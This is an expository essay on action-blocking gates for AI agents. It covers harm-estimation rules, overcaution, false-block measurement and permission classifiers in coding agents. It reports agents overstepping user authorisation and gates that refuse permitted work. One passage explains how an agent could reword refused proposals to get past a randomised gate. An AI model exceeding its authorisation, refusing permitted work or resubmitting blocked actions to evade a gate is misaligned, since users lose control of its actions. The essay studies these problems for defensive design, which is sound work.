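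The results of the plausible-set rule depended on *α*. When *α* was close to 1, the gate rarely vetoed anything and deaths were frequent. When it was close to 0, the gate vetoed nearly everything, even with loose thresholds, so both deaths and rewards were low. At values in between, the rule performed much like the average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The weighted-harm rule was about as restrictive as the plausible-set rule with a small *α*.

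The true list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires *α* below about 0.005%. At values that small, the gate blocks nearly everything. With a large *α*, the estimates still exceeded the true risk more often than the theory guarantees, but mainly for the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimates were usually too low.

The test favours the average, which is calibrated here because the true list was always among the candidates, the prior matched how the experimenters drew that list, and the agent could compute the posterior exactly. The experiment therefore shows the drawback of the extra caution when the estimator has no systematic error, but not how much the caution helps when it does.

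### The worst case as a rule of choice

Judging an action by the worst theory in a set is a form of maxmin expected utility. Instead of a single probability distribution, the decision-maker has a set *C* of them, and values an option *f* at

min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[*u*(*f*)],

where *u* measures how good each outcome is. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest value.

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved which preferences this formula describes. Ordinary expected utility requires that someone who prefers *f* to *g* also prefers a lottery between *f* and any third option to the same lottery between *g* and that option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is equally good in every state of the world. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either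 one.

For example, suppose an urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on red and a bet on black may seem equally good, but either could have no chance of winning. Tossing a coin to choose the colour gives an even chance of winning whatever is in the urn. The axioms allow someone to pay extra for the coin toss, but ordinary expected utility doesn't.

If blocking is worth zero, a maxmin gate applies the usual threshold, *B*/(*B* + *L*), to the highest harm estimate in the set. The plausible-set rule therefore follows a coherent preference. But the theorem doesn't show that an operator should have that preference or determine which theories belong in the set. If blocking can also do harm, a maxmin gate has to compare the worst case for acting with the worst case for blocking.

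The rule also ignores how plausible a theory is once it is in the set. Suppose *α* is 0.05%, one theory predicts certain harm, and all the others predict a 0.1% chance of harm. If the alarming theory's posterior falls from 0.051% to 0.049%, the cautious estimate drops from 100% to 0.1%. The average barely changes, from 0.151% to 0.149%.

### Some theory condemns almost anything

For any action that nobody has taken, there is a theory that predicts disaster from that action and agrees with the true theory about everything else. Only taking the action can refute this theory. Until someone does, no amount of other data changes the ratio of its posterior probability to the true theory's.

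Suppose the ratio is 0.1% and the true theory has nearly all the rest of the posterior. The alarming theory adds about 0.1 percentage points to the average, which hardly affects a gate with a 1% threshold. But with *α* at 0.05%, the plausible-set rule blocks the action permanently. An average can also include the risk that not acting will bring disaster, which a maximum over the harms of acting leaves out.

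This is why more data doesn't solve the problem of limiting overcaution, which Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists as an open problem ("moderate overcautiousness"). The problem is hard because the theories that cause the overcaution also provide the protection. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses them to prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event, because its set of plausible theories includes one in which that event ends all reward forever. The designers don't have to define the disaster in advance or even think of it.

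The proof applies equally to harmless events. An agent's first message to a new customer also has no precedent, and the prior determines whether the agent avoids it. A prior that favours simple theories makes the agent most cautious about unprecedented events with short descriptions, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones.

Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which an average may give no protection. Suppose the estimator learns about harm from a log. One theory predicts actual harm, and another predicts what the log will record. Both fit the data equally well until something corrupts the log, after which the data favour the theory about the log. With a small enough *α*, the plausible set will very probably contain both theories while the log is intact. If the theory about actual harm predicts harm from tampering with the log, the gate can block the first attempt.

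### Asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter address overcaution by letting the agent hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent takes its most probable theories until they cover a share *β* of the posterior, such as 95%, and finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those theories.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one theory of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. If that exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when every option has a worst-case reward of zero.

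An overcautious agent therefore asks for help instead of stopping. If the mentor takes the unprecedented action and nothing terrible happens, the theory that predicted disaster loses its weight. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can do better than the mentor if, for example, the mentor picks between two actions by tossing a coin, because the agent learns to favour the one with the higher reward.

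The pessimism this requires can be extreme. The probability that the agent causes a given unprecedented event is at most

(1 − *β*) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the prior of the true theory and *c* is the prior of its alarming twin as a fraction of *w*. If both are 1%, keeping the risk to 5% requires *β* to be 99.9995%. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help, because it raises the true theory's probability before the agent takes over. The results also put no limit on how long learning takes, and the calculations are infeasible except with very simple sets of theories.

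Later work proved stronger guarantees by making more assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without further assumptions, an agent either asks a mentor for help indefinitely or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also showed that the agent can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor and asks for help in a shrinking share of situations.

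That agent asks when a situation is unlike those it has seen, and assumes what it learned in one situation applies to similar ones. The limit on its total loss grows as *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, making the task a million times longer reduces the limit on the average loss per step by a little less than half.

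These mentors choose the action themselves, which matters for a gate. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions in somebody else's plan, even if they would never have produced that sequence. A reviewer who approves an agent's proposals therefore provides weaker protection than the theorems describe.

### Moving the caution into the threshold

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe LawZero's 2026 design, which trains a predictor to approximate the posterior average over everything the data leave uncertain. The design no longer searches for a cautious theory. Training scores the predictor only on its fit to a fixed dataset, not on the effects of its answers, so it is not rewarded for skewing an estimate to influence what people do.

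A separate layer of code decides whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system answers and if it abstains, and calculates

added risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld,

counting negative results as zero. The system withholds the answer if the added risk reaches the threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance that they would at 55%, and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30%. The system returns no prediction.

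Measuring added risk in log-odds can treat very different increases in expected harm as equal. If abstaining carries a 0.1% risk and answering 0.3%, the added risk is about 1.1. It is also about 1.1 if the risks are 10% and 25%, although answering then adds 75 times as much expected harm. The choice between log-odds and expected harm matters little if the risk of abstaining is nearly the same for every question.

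Bengio and colleagues also allow a margin for the predictor's errors. If the posterior probability of harm must stay below 1%, and the predictor's estimate is very probably within 0.4 percentage points of that probability, the gate should accept only estimates below 0.6%. This margin covers the predictor's error in approximating the posterior, which more computation can reduce, but not the gap between the posterior and the truth.

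An honest predictor reports the committee's average, 0.89%, so an operator worried about the tenth member's estimate must lower the threshold. The lower threshold would also block an action with a 0.89% risk estimated from long experience. The average still reflects some caution, because a plausible dangerous reading of a request raises it, but only in proportion to that reading's probability.

The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose errors happen to help a harmful plan succeed. It bounds the probability of this by

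(largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss) × (how much training can increase that share).

Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors should be small, but they can't compute either one in practice, and they report no experiments. They also leave out errors caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents built around the predictor. They write that it is a separate question whether the data contain enough information to identify a hazard from the posterior. These omissions include much of what an operator needs to know to gate an agent's actions.

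### When no theory on the list is right

The cautious rules of 2024 don't fill that gap either, because their guarantees fail when the true theory is missing from the estimator's models. Suppose the earlier script, with its 2% harm rate, is judged by an estimator whose only models put the rate at 0.1% and 10%, with equal priors. The posterior settles on 0.1%, and each rule eventually lets the script run. The table assumes a 1% threshold and a record from typical runs made outside the gate.

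| Estimate | Gate allows the script after about |
|---|---|
| Average | 230 runs |
| Plausible set, *α* = 2.5% | 360 runs |
| Weighted harm | 450 runs |
| Plausible set, *α* = 0.05% | 750 runs |
| Plausible set, *α* = 0.0001% | 1,360 runs |

If one of the two models were true, any *α* below 2.5% would give a 95% guarantee. Here neither is true, and an *α* 25,000 times smaller than that only delays the error by about 1,000 runs. The cautious estimate starts at 10% and then drops to 0.1%, without coming close to 2%.

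The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. Neither theory gains a lasting advantage, but chance shifts nearly all the posterior probability from one to the other and back infinitely often. The same would happen with the script if its harm rate were about 2.2%, and a gate using the plausible-set rule would keep switching between allowing and blocking it.

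Caution therefore helps when the right theory is on the list but has lost some weight, and when the data can't distinguish it from its rivals. Caution can't make up for a theory that is missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only a partial explanation of the data, such as a story about what could go wrong, but they leave this to future work.

### One action or ten thousand

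The strongest reason to look beyond the average is that errors can repeat. An action with a known 1% risk each time gets the same estimate as one with a 1% chance of causing harm every time, as with the earlier server restart and unfamiliar script. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that averaging over theories removes the distinction between these two kinds of risk.

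| | Known 1% risk each time | 1% chance that every action is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm from one action | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of harms in 10,000 actions | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of no harm in 10,000 actions | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance of more than 1,000 harms | practically zero | 1% |

With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, both sets of 10,000 actions are worth zero on average. Which one is worse depends on how the damage adds up. If a single harm would destroy the company, the known risk is far worse, because it makes at least one harm almost certain. If the company could absorb 100 harms but would lose 5 million in total from 10,000, the known risk is still worth zero on average and the other set is worth −40,100.

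The plausible-set rule with *α* below 1% estimates the known risk at 1% and the uncertain one at 100%. It therefore blocks the wrong action in the first case and the right one in the second. The operator needs a joint prediction, which gives the probability of each combination of outcomes over many actions. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates this with two forecasters who both give a coin a one-third chance of tails. One thinks the tosses are independent, and the other thinks the coin always lands the same way. The first therefore gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3. With joint predictions, an operator can average the loss over the whole run and doesn't need a pessimistic estimate.

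Good estimates for single cases don't ensure good predictions about several cases together. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found clear differences between methods when it scored ten predictions jointly. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a small addition to an image classifier hardly changed its single predictions but greatly improved its joint ones. The classifier with this addition beat an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer parameters than two of those networks. Neither experiment involved estimating harm.

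Repeated errors matter for LawZero's design too. Bengio and colleagues imagine a harmful chatbot that the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 times, 100 times for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single false belief caused all the errors, for example that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, the share could be as high as one in 100.

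Many small risks that each pass the gate can also add up. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on how much a whole deployment can add to the log-odds of harm, but they assume the ideal system meets it. If the increases summed and the limit allowed the odds of harm to double over 10,000 releases, each release could raise the odds by only about 0.007%.

An operator who is unsure whether every action is harmful can learn from the first one, which is an advantage over facing a known risk. If harm shows immediately, the operator can run the action once and stop if it does damage. With *L* = 99, this plan is worth about 9,900 on average, while the known 1% risk is still worth zero. A gate that blocks the action because one plausible theory predicts disaster gives up almost all of that value. But if the damage stays hidden until all 10,000 actions have run, the operator learns nothing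 from the trial. And if the loss from a single harm exceeds about 990,000, even one trial isn't worth the risk, so somebody has to examine the action without running it.

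## Can a gate find out that it blocks too much?

The operator can usually see whether an action the gate allowed did harm, but nobody learns whether a blocked action would have been harmless. An estimator that learns from this record will therefore correct its misses but not its false blocks.

Suppose the estimator's starting estimate for one kind of action is equivalent to having seen one harm in 500 trials, but the true rate is 5%. A gate with a 1% threshold allows the action at first. After about 100 runs and five harms, the estimate reaches six in 600, or 1%, and the gate blocks the action after the next harm.

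Suppose the belief about another kind of action is equivalent to one harm in 20 trials, while the true rate is 0.2%. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, each run would be worth 0.8 on average. But the estimate is 5%, so the gate blocks the action, and the count stays at one in 20 however often the agent proposes it. If the action did run, 80 harmless trials would lower the estimate to 1%, just low enough to pass. At the true rate, 80 trials cause 0.16 harms on average, and there is an 85% chance that they cause none.

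A pessimistic gate is harder to correct. If it uses the upper 95% limit of the same belief, it needs 280 harmless trials instead of 80, and running that many trials would cause an expected 0.56 harms.

### What a strict gate's log can't show

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). A judge finds out whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only by granting it. The paper compares algorithms with judges without guessing the missing outcomes, by relying on some judges being more lenient than others. An algorithm can pick whom to detain among the people a lenient judge released, and the outcomes of everyone it would still release are known.

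This works only for rules stricter than the one that produced the record. D'Amour (2025) recalls the same difficulty at a company that made very small loans, in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Repayment records showed whether a model was right when it was stricter than the loan officers, but not when it was more lenient, because those loans had never been made. Stripe, a payments company, gives its customers a similar warning about rules that allow more payments, since nobody knows which of the blocked payments were fraudulent.

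In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, raising the threshold from 1% to 2% would release 1,600 of them. An operator with only the strict gate's log can't tell how many of those would be harmful, so the change could have any result from a gain of 1,600, if none are, to a loss of 158,400, if all are. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows this kind of range by randomly assigning cases to two decision-makers and combining their records.

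Retraining on the log doesn't help either. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a rule learned only from the cases that a fixed threshold accepted is worse than one learned from all cases. In its simulations, the strictest starting thresholds left too little data to learn a useful rule.

### Why unbiased learning still ends up too negative

Organisation researchers call the same asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and novel options. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but also makes learners persist longer with options that really are bad.

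A learner can underestimate an option even without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The first two samples therefore count for more in the final average when they are bad. Across learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are below zero.

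Denrell also proves that Bayesian learners have no such bias on average, but that in the standard case of bell-curve payoffs and priors, most still end up too negative. A gate can have the same problem. Suppose its belief, equivalent to one harm in 20 trials, correctly describes how harm rates vary across many kinds of action. The 5% estimate is then calibrated, but the gate permanently blocks the about 17% of those kinds whose true harm rate is below 1%.

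### When is a trial worth its price?

The estimator predicts an average loss of 4 from running the blocked action once, so a gate that evaluates only the next action will never try it. A trial can be worthwhile only if it improves later decisions.

Eighty harmless trials bring the estimate exactly to the threshold, where running the action is worth nothing, so an operator who wants a gain needs more. Suppose the operator requires 180 harmless runs in a row, which would lower the estimate to 0.5%, and blocks the action permanently at the first harm. Under the starting belief, the chance of completing the series is 19/199, or just under 10%, and the trials lose about 45 on average. If the series succeeds, each later run is worth 0.5. The plan breaks even if the agent would then perform the action about 950 more times. It is therefore worthwhile for a routine job that many agents do every day,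 but not for a one-off request.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studied beliefs of this kind. If later rewards count for less than immediate ones, the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. It accepts some cases at an expected loss because their outcomes are informative. Once it stops accepting cases, its belief never changes again, so even the best policy can block a good option forever. If only the average reward over an endless future matters, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting, because losses from a finite number of trials don't affect that average.

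These calculations assume that work continues after a harm. If the harm destroyed the company, there would be no later decisions for a trial to improve. The first trial would carry an estimated 5% chance of that disaster, so the operator needs to get evidence without running the action for real.

### Letting a few blocked actions through

For harms that the operator can tolerate, the simplest remedy is to let through a small random share of the actions that the gate would otherwise block. Learning theorists have worked out how large this share should be by studying a problem called "apple tasting". *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced the problem, in which a learner finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it.

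Suppose a learner that saw every outcome would discard at most *M* good apples before it had corrected all its errors. If it never found out whether the apples it discarded were good, it could repeat one error forever. If it has a probability *q* of tasting each apple it would otherwise discard, an error lasts for about 1/*q* discards before a tasting exposes it. Over *T* apples, it makes at most *qT* extra tastings and wrongly discards about *M*/*q* apples. The sum of these is smallest when *q* = √(*M*/*T*), and is then 2√(*TM*).

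With 10,000 proposals and *M* = 4, the gate should let through 2% of the proposals it would otherwise block, and it makes at most about 400 extra mistakes. These figures apply when a harmful run is no worse than a needless block. If a harmful run is 99 times as bad, the same reasoning lowers the share to 0.2%.

Two cases in *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) show that the gate's default matters a great deal. If only one of an unlimited number of kinds of action is harmful, a gate that allows everything until it sees a harm makes one mistake. If only one kind is harmless, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of proposed actions, although a gate that saw every outcome would make only one.

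*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that a learner can succeed without random trials if one of the candidate rules is exactly right. But random trials make it easy to measure false blocks. Manapat gives a made-up example with a million payments in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at Stripe. The system would block 100,000 of them but lets through a random 5%, and 1,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be legitimate. Each stands for 20 payments, so blocking all 100,000 would stop about 20,000 legitimate ones. Another 890,000 legitimate payments pass, so the false-block rate would be about 2.2% of all legitimate payments.

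Manapat recommends letting through more payments near the threshold and very few with high scores, while keeping the resulting fraud within a fixed budget. Each payment's weight is then 1 divided by its chance of being let through. In the example of 10,000 actions, a trial loses 1 on average in the group with a 2% risk and 14 in the group with a 15% risk. A loss limit of 80 allows 80 trials in the first group or about six in the second.

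If a gate randomly allows some actions it would otherwise refuse, an agent could exploit this by rewording its refused proposals. If each version has a 5% chance of being allowed, an agent that submits 20 versions of the same action has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The operator should make the random draw once per task and apply the result to every later version.

*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that chooses trials by optimism rather than at random. The method adds doubtful loan applications to the training data as if the applicants had repaid, retrains the model, and lends if the new model predicts repayment. One invented repayment has little effect where the lender has seen many similar defaults, but it can change the decision where data are scarce. This is the reverse of the penalty in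 offline reinforcement learning, where the learner can't collect more data. A gate using this method would direct its trials to the least familiar actions, which is reasonable only if their worst outcome is tolerable.

### Trials in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a computer system where damage can't spread. One sandbox run is enough to test the earlier script that wipes the disk either every time or never. The 80 trials of the action with the 0.2% harm rate would use only computing time.

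Researchers can also use sandboxes to count false blocks directly, because they know which test tasks are harmless. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares blocking only at Level 4 of a guard's scale with blocking from Level 2 upwards. On familiar kinds of test, the stricter rule reduced successful attacks from 8.2% to 3.0% but raised the share of harmless episodes wrongly blocked from 7.5% to 12.5%. On unfamiliar kinds, it reduced successful attacks from 7.9% to 2.6% but raised false blocks from 5.9% to 17.8%. A strict rule's false-block rate on familiar work can therefore be much lower than its rate on unfamiliar work.

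The sandbox also has to start in the right state. In *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one coding agent took over a workspace from another. The second agent broke the safety rules in 11.5% of these handovers. It broke them in 17.8% of runs when it started the same tasks in a clean sandbox, and in about 11.8% when it started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace.

### Asking people about a sample of blocks

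Human review is safer than a live trial because the blocked action doesn't run. For *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers independently assessed 300 runs of a coding agent with a guard. In 129 runs, the guard prevented an abnormal action that had occurred when the agent ran without it, and in 100 of those it left all the harmless work intact. But 55 of the 300 runs, or 18%, lost some harmless work. The main remaining problem was agents giving up after a block when they could safely have continued with the rest of the task.

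Those reviewers could compare each run with one made without the guard. Someone reviewing an ordinary block has only an opinion about what would have happened without it, so any false-block rate for live work based on such reviews depends on those opinions. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on real traffic for Claude Code's gate, but it doesn't explain who decided which blocked actions were harmless.

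Reviewers' mistakes matter more for setting the threshold than for counting false blocks. Suppose reviewers overlook half of the harmful actions in the group with a 2% risk. They then estimate that 99% of the actions are harmless instead of 98%, which barely changes the count of false blocks. But they also estimate the risk at 1%, which is just low enough for the gate to allow the whole group. A mentor who carries out the action, as in Cohen and Hutter's scheme, shows what the action actually does, but may cause harm by doing so.

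### Replaying from a saved state

Zhao and colleagues combined a log with reruns from saved states. A coding agent worked through 7,200 episodes in a sandbox while a monitor scored every action and a gate let all of them run. The log therefore contains the outcomes of actions that a stricter gate would have blocked. They used the log to assess two such gates, which would refuse high-scoring actions and let the agent try something else.

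The stricter one would have intervened in 2,929 episodes. The published counts imply that about 840 of these, or 29%, ended without harm when every action ran. They make up about 18% of all harmless episodes, which is the gate's false-block rate counted by episode instead of by action.

Nobody can tell from the log what the agent would do after a refusal. Harm would occur in 10% of episodes if the agent always stopped there, and in 45% if it always went on to do harm when it had steps left. Zhao and colleagues had saved the state of the sandbox before each high-scoring action. To find out what the agent would do, they restored the state from before the first action the gate would block, refused that action and let the agent continue.

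Harm occurred in 387 of the episodes where the gate wouldn't have intervened, in 23 where it would have intervened only at the last step, and in 730 of the reruns. The predicted harm rate was therefore 1,140/7,200, or 15.8%, and the rate when the gate ran live was 16.5%. For the other gate, the predicted rate was 27.9% and the live rate was 28.8%. Both predictions were within the preset margin of 1.5 percentage points. Once the log existed, the reruns needed 15% as many calls to the agent as the live tests of both gates.

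An operator whose gate is already strict has a harder task, because the log contains no outcomes for blocked actions. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording the log under the most permissive gate that is safe and using it to judge stricter ones. Where no permissive gate is safe, the operator could save the state at each block and later run the blocked action in a restored copy. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, since every log in their experiments came from a gate that allowed everything. They also checked the restored states only by comparing files. A copy of the files can show what a clean-up script deletes, but not how a customer would have reacted to an email that the gate blocked.

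## Does a gate that refuses too often get bypassed?

People who work with an agent notice every interruption, and many of them can switch the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures from the months when Claude Code normally asked its user before running a command. Users approved 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all the prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python, so they allow practically anything.

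Users can approve 97% of prompts without being careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if 1% of an agent's proposals were harmful. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work but only 3% of its individual requests for permission. That comparison is still loose, because people can reject a safe plan when they want something else.

### What the testers approved

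To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier allowed only six of the commands that testers refused, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

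Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain this, but so would learning, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command wiped the machine, so developers may be more careful. Every planted command was dangerous, so the comparison doesn't measure false blocks, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

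Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because users choose the mode and some choose manual approval for dangerous work. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check each action by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes work.

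### Did the prompts cause the bypassing?

Unlike a probability gate, permission prompts interrupt the user for whole classes of action, however low the risk of the particular command, and the user can approve the action immediately. The figures therefore show how people treat frequent interruptions, not how they would react to a pessimistic estimate of harm.

They also don't prove that interruptions made people switch the checks off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, though they had hardly had time to tire of the prompts. Experienced users gave the agent more freedom, which could reflect fatigue, growing trust or better models. Some sessions without checks may run on disposable machines, where little can go wrong.

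Two customer stories offer some direct testimony that fatigue matters. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks entirely. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated the prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to do without them. Vorwerck says one engineer there began building his own gate, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. A vendor chose to publish these stories, so they show that such pressure exists but not how common it is.

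Before April 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex had much the same choice. They could either approve actions frequently or give the agent full access, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. OpenAI then added a separate agent that reviews actions in the user's place. Claude Code likewise now starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

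### A strict first stage and a careful second one

Anthropic's classifier, as the company described it in March 2026, decides in up to two stages. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. The gate blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

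| | False blocks, ordinary actions | Misses, real cases | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but also lets through about 11% of the real harmful actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate is rough because it comes from only 52 cases. If it represents nine misses, the exact 95% interval is about 8% to 30%.

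In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

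The second stage is worth having only if harm is rare enough. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful actions among 10,000, *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, the total would be about 8,400 with the first stage alone and about 8,200 with both. If only ten actions were harmful, the totals would be about 9,100 and 9,800. These totals don't include how users react to the first stage alone making 21 times as many false blocks as both stages together.

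At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions that the classifier checks has about a 10% chance of containing a refusal. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts contained one. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false blocks alone would produce the same figure if a typical session contained that many harmless checked actions.

### When the user doesn't state the limits

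*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on much harder cases. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel old computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. The agent often has to infer which items the user means, and the permitted items sit beside similar ones that it must not touch. An action counts as unauthorised if it affects any item outside the permitted set.

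The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and the gate let through 81% of the unauthorised ones. Part of the reason is that auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, because users can review those edits through version control. In the benchmark, some of those files represented the jobs and stored data themselves. Of the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

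These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which an agent had overstepped, while AmPermBench was designed to put nearly every decision close to the boundary. Neither figure predicts the miss rate on a different mix of work. A language model labeled the benchmark's actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

The gate was stricter with requests involving high-impact systems, such as those in live use, but this helped little. The false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%, while the miss rate fell only from 88% to 75%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with the gate and 29.7% without it.

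A gate can miss fewer unauthorised actions without becoming stricter. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on the automatic checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. They then added a sentence stating the limits (for example, that the agent may delete only the user's own files in one program's test environment) and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

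| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Yang and colleagues' miss rates here cover all 143 unauthorised actions. Both error rates fell because the checkers had better information. More capable checkers didn't reliably help. Replacing Claude Code's checker with a stronger model cut its misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

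When the agents themselves received the stated limits, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs. But these limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Users would have to write their own, and an incomplete list might help much less.

### Tornado warnings and drug alerts

Researchers have studied for decades whether people stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in that ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

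But issuing fewer warnings wouldn't necessarily have saved lives. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about the same size, so the weather service probably couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in exchange for better detection, or worse detection in exchange for fewer false alarms. American forecasters later raised their threshold for warnings. They issued fewer false alarms but missed more storms and gave people less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit.

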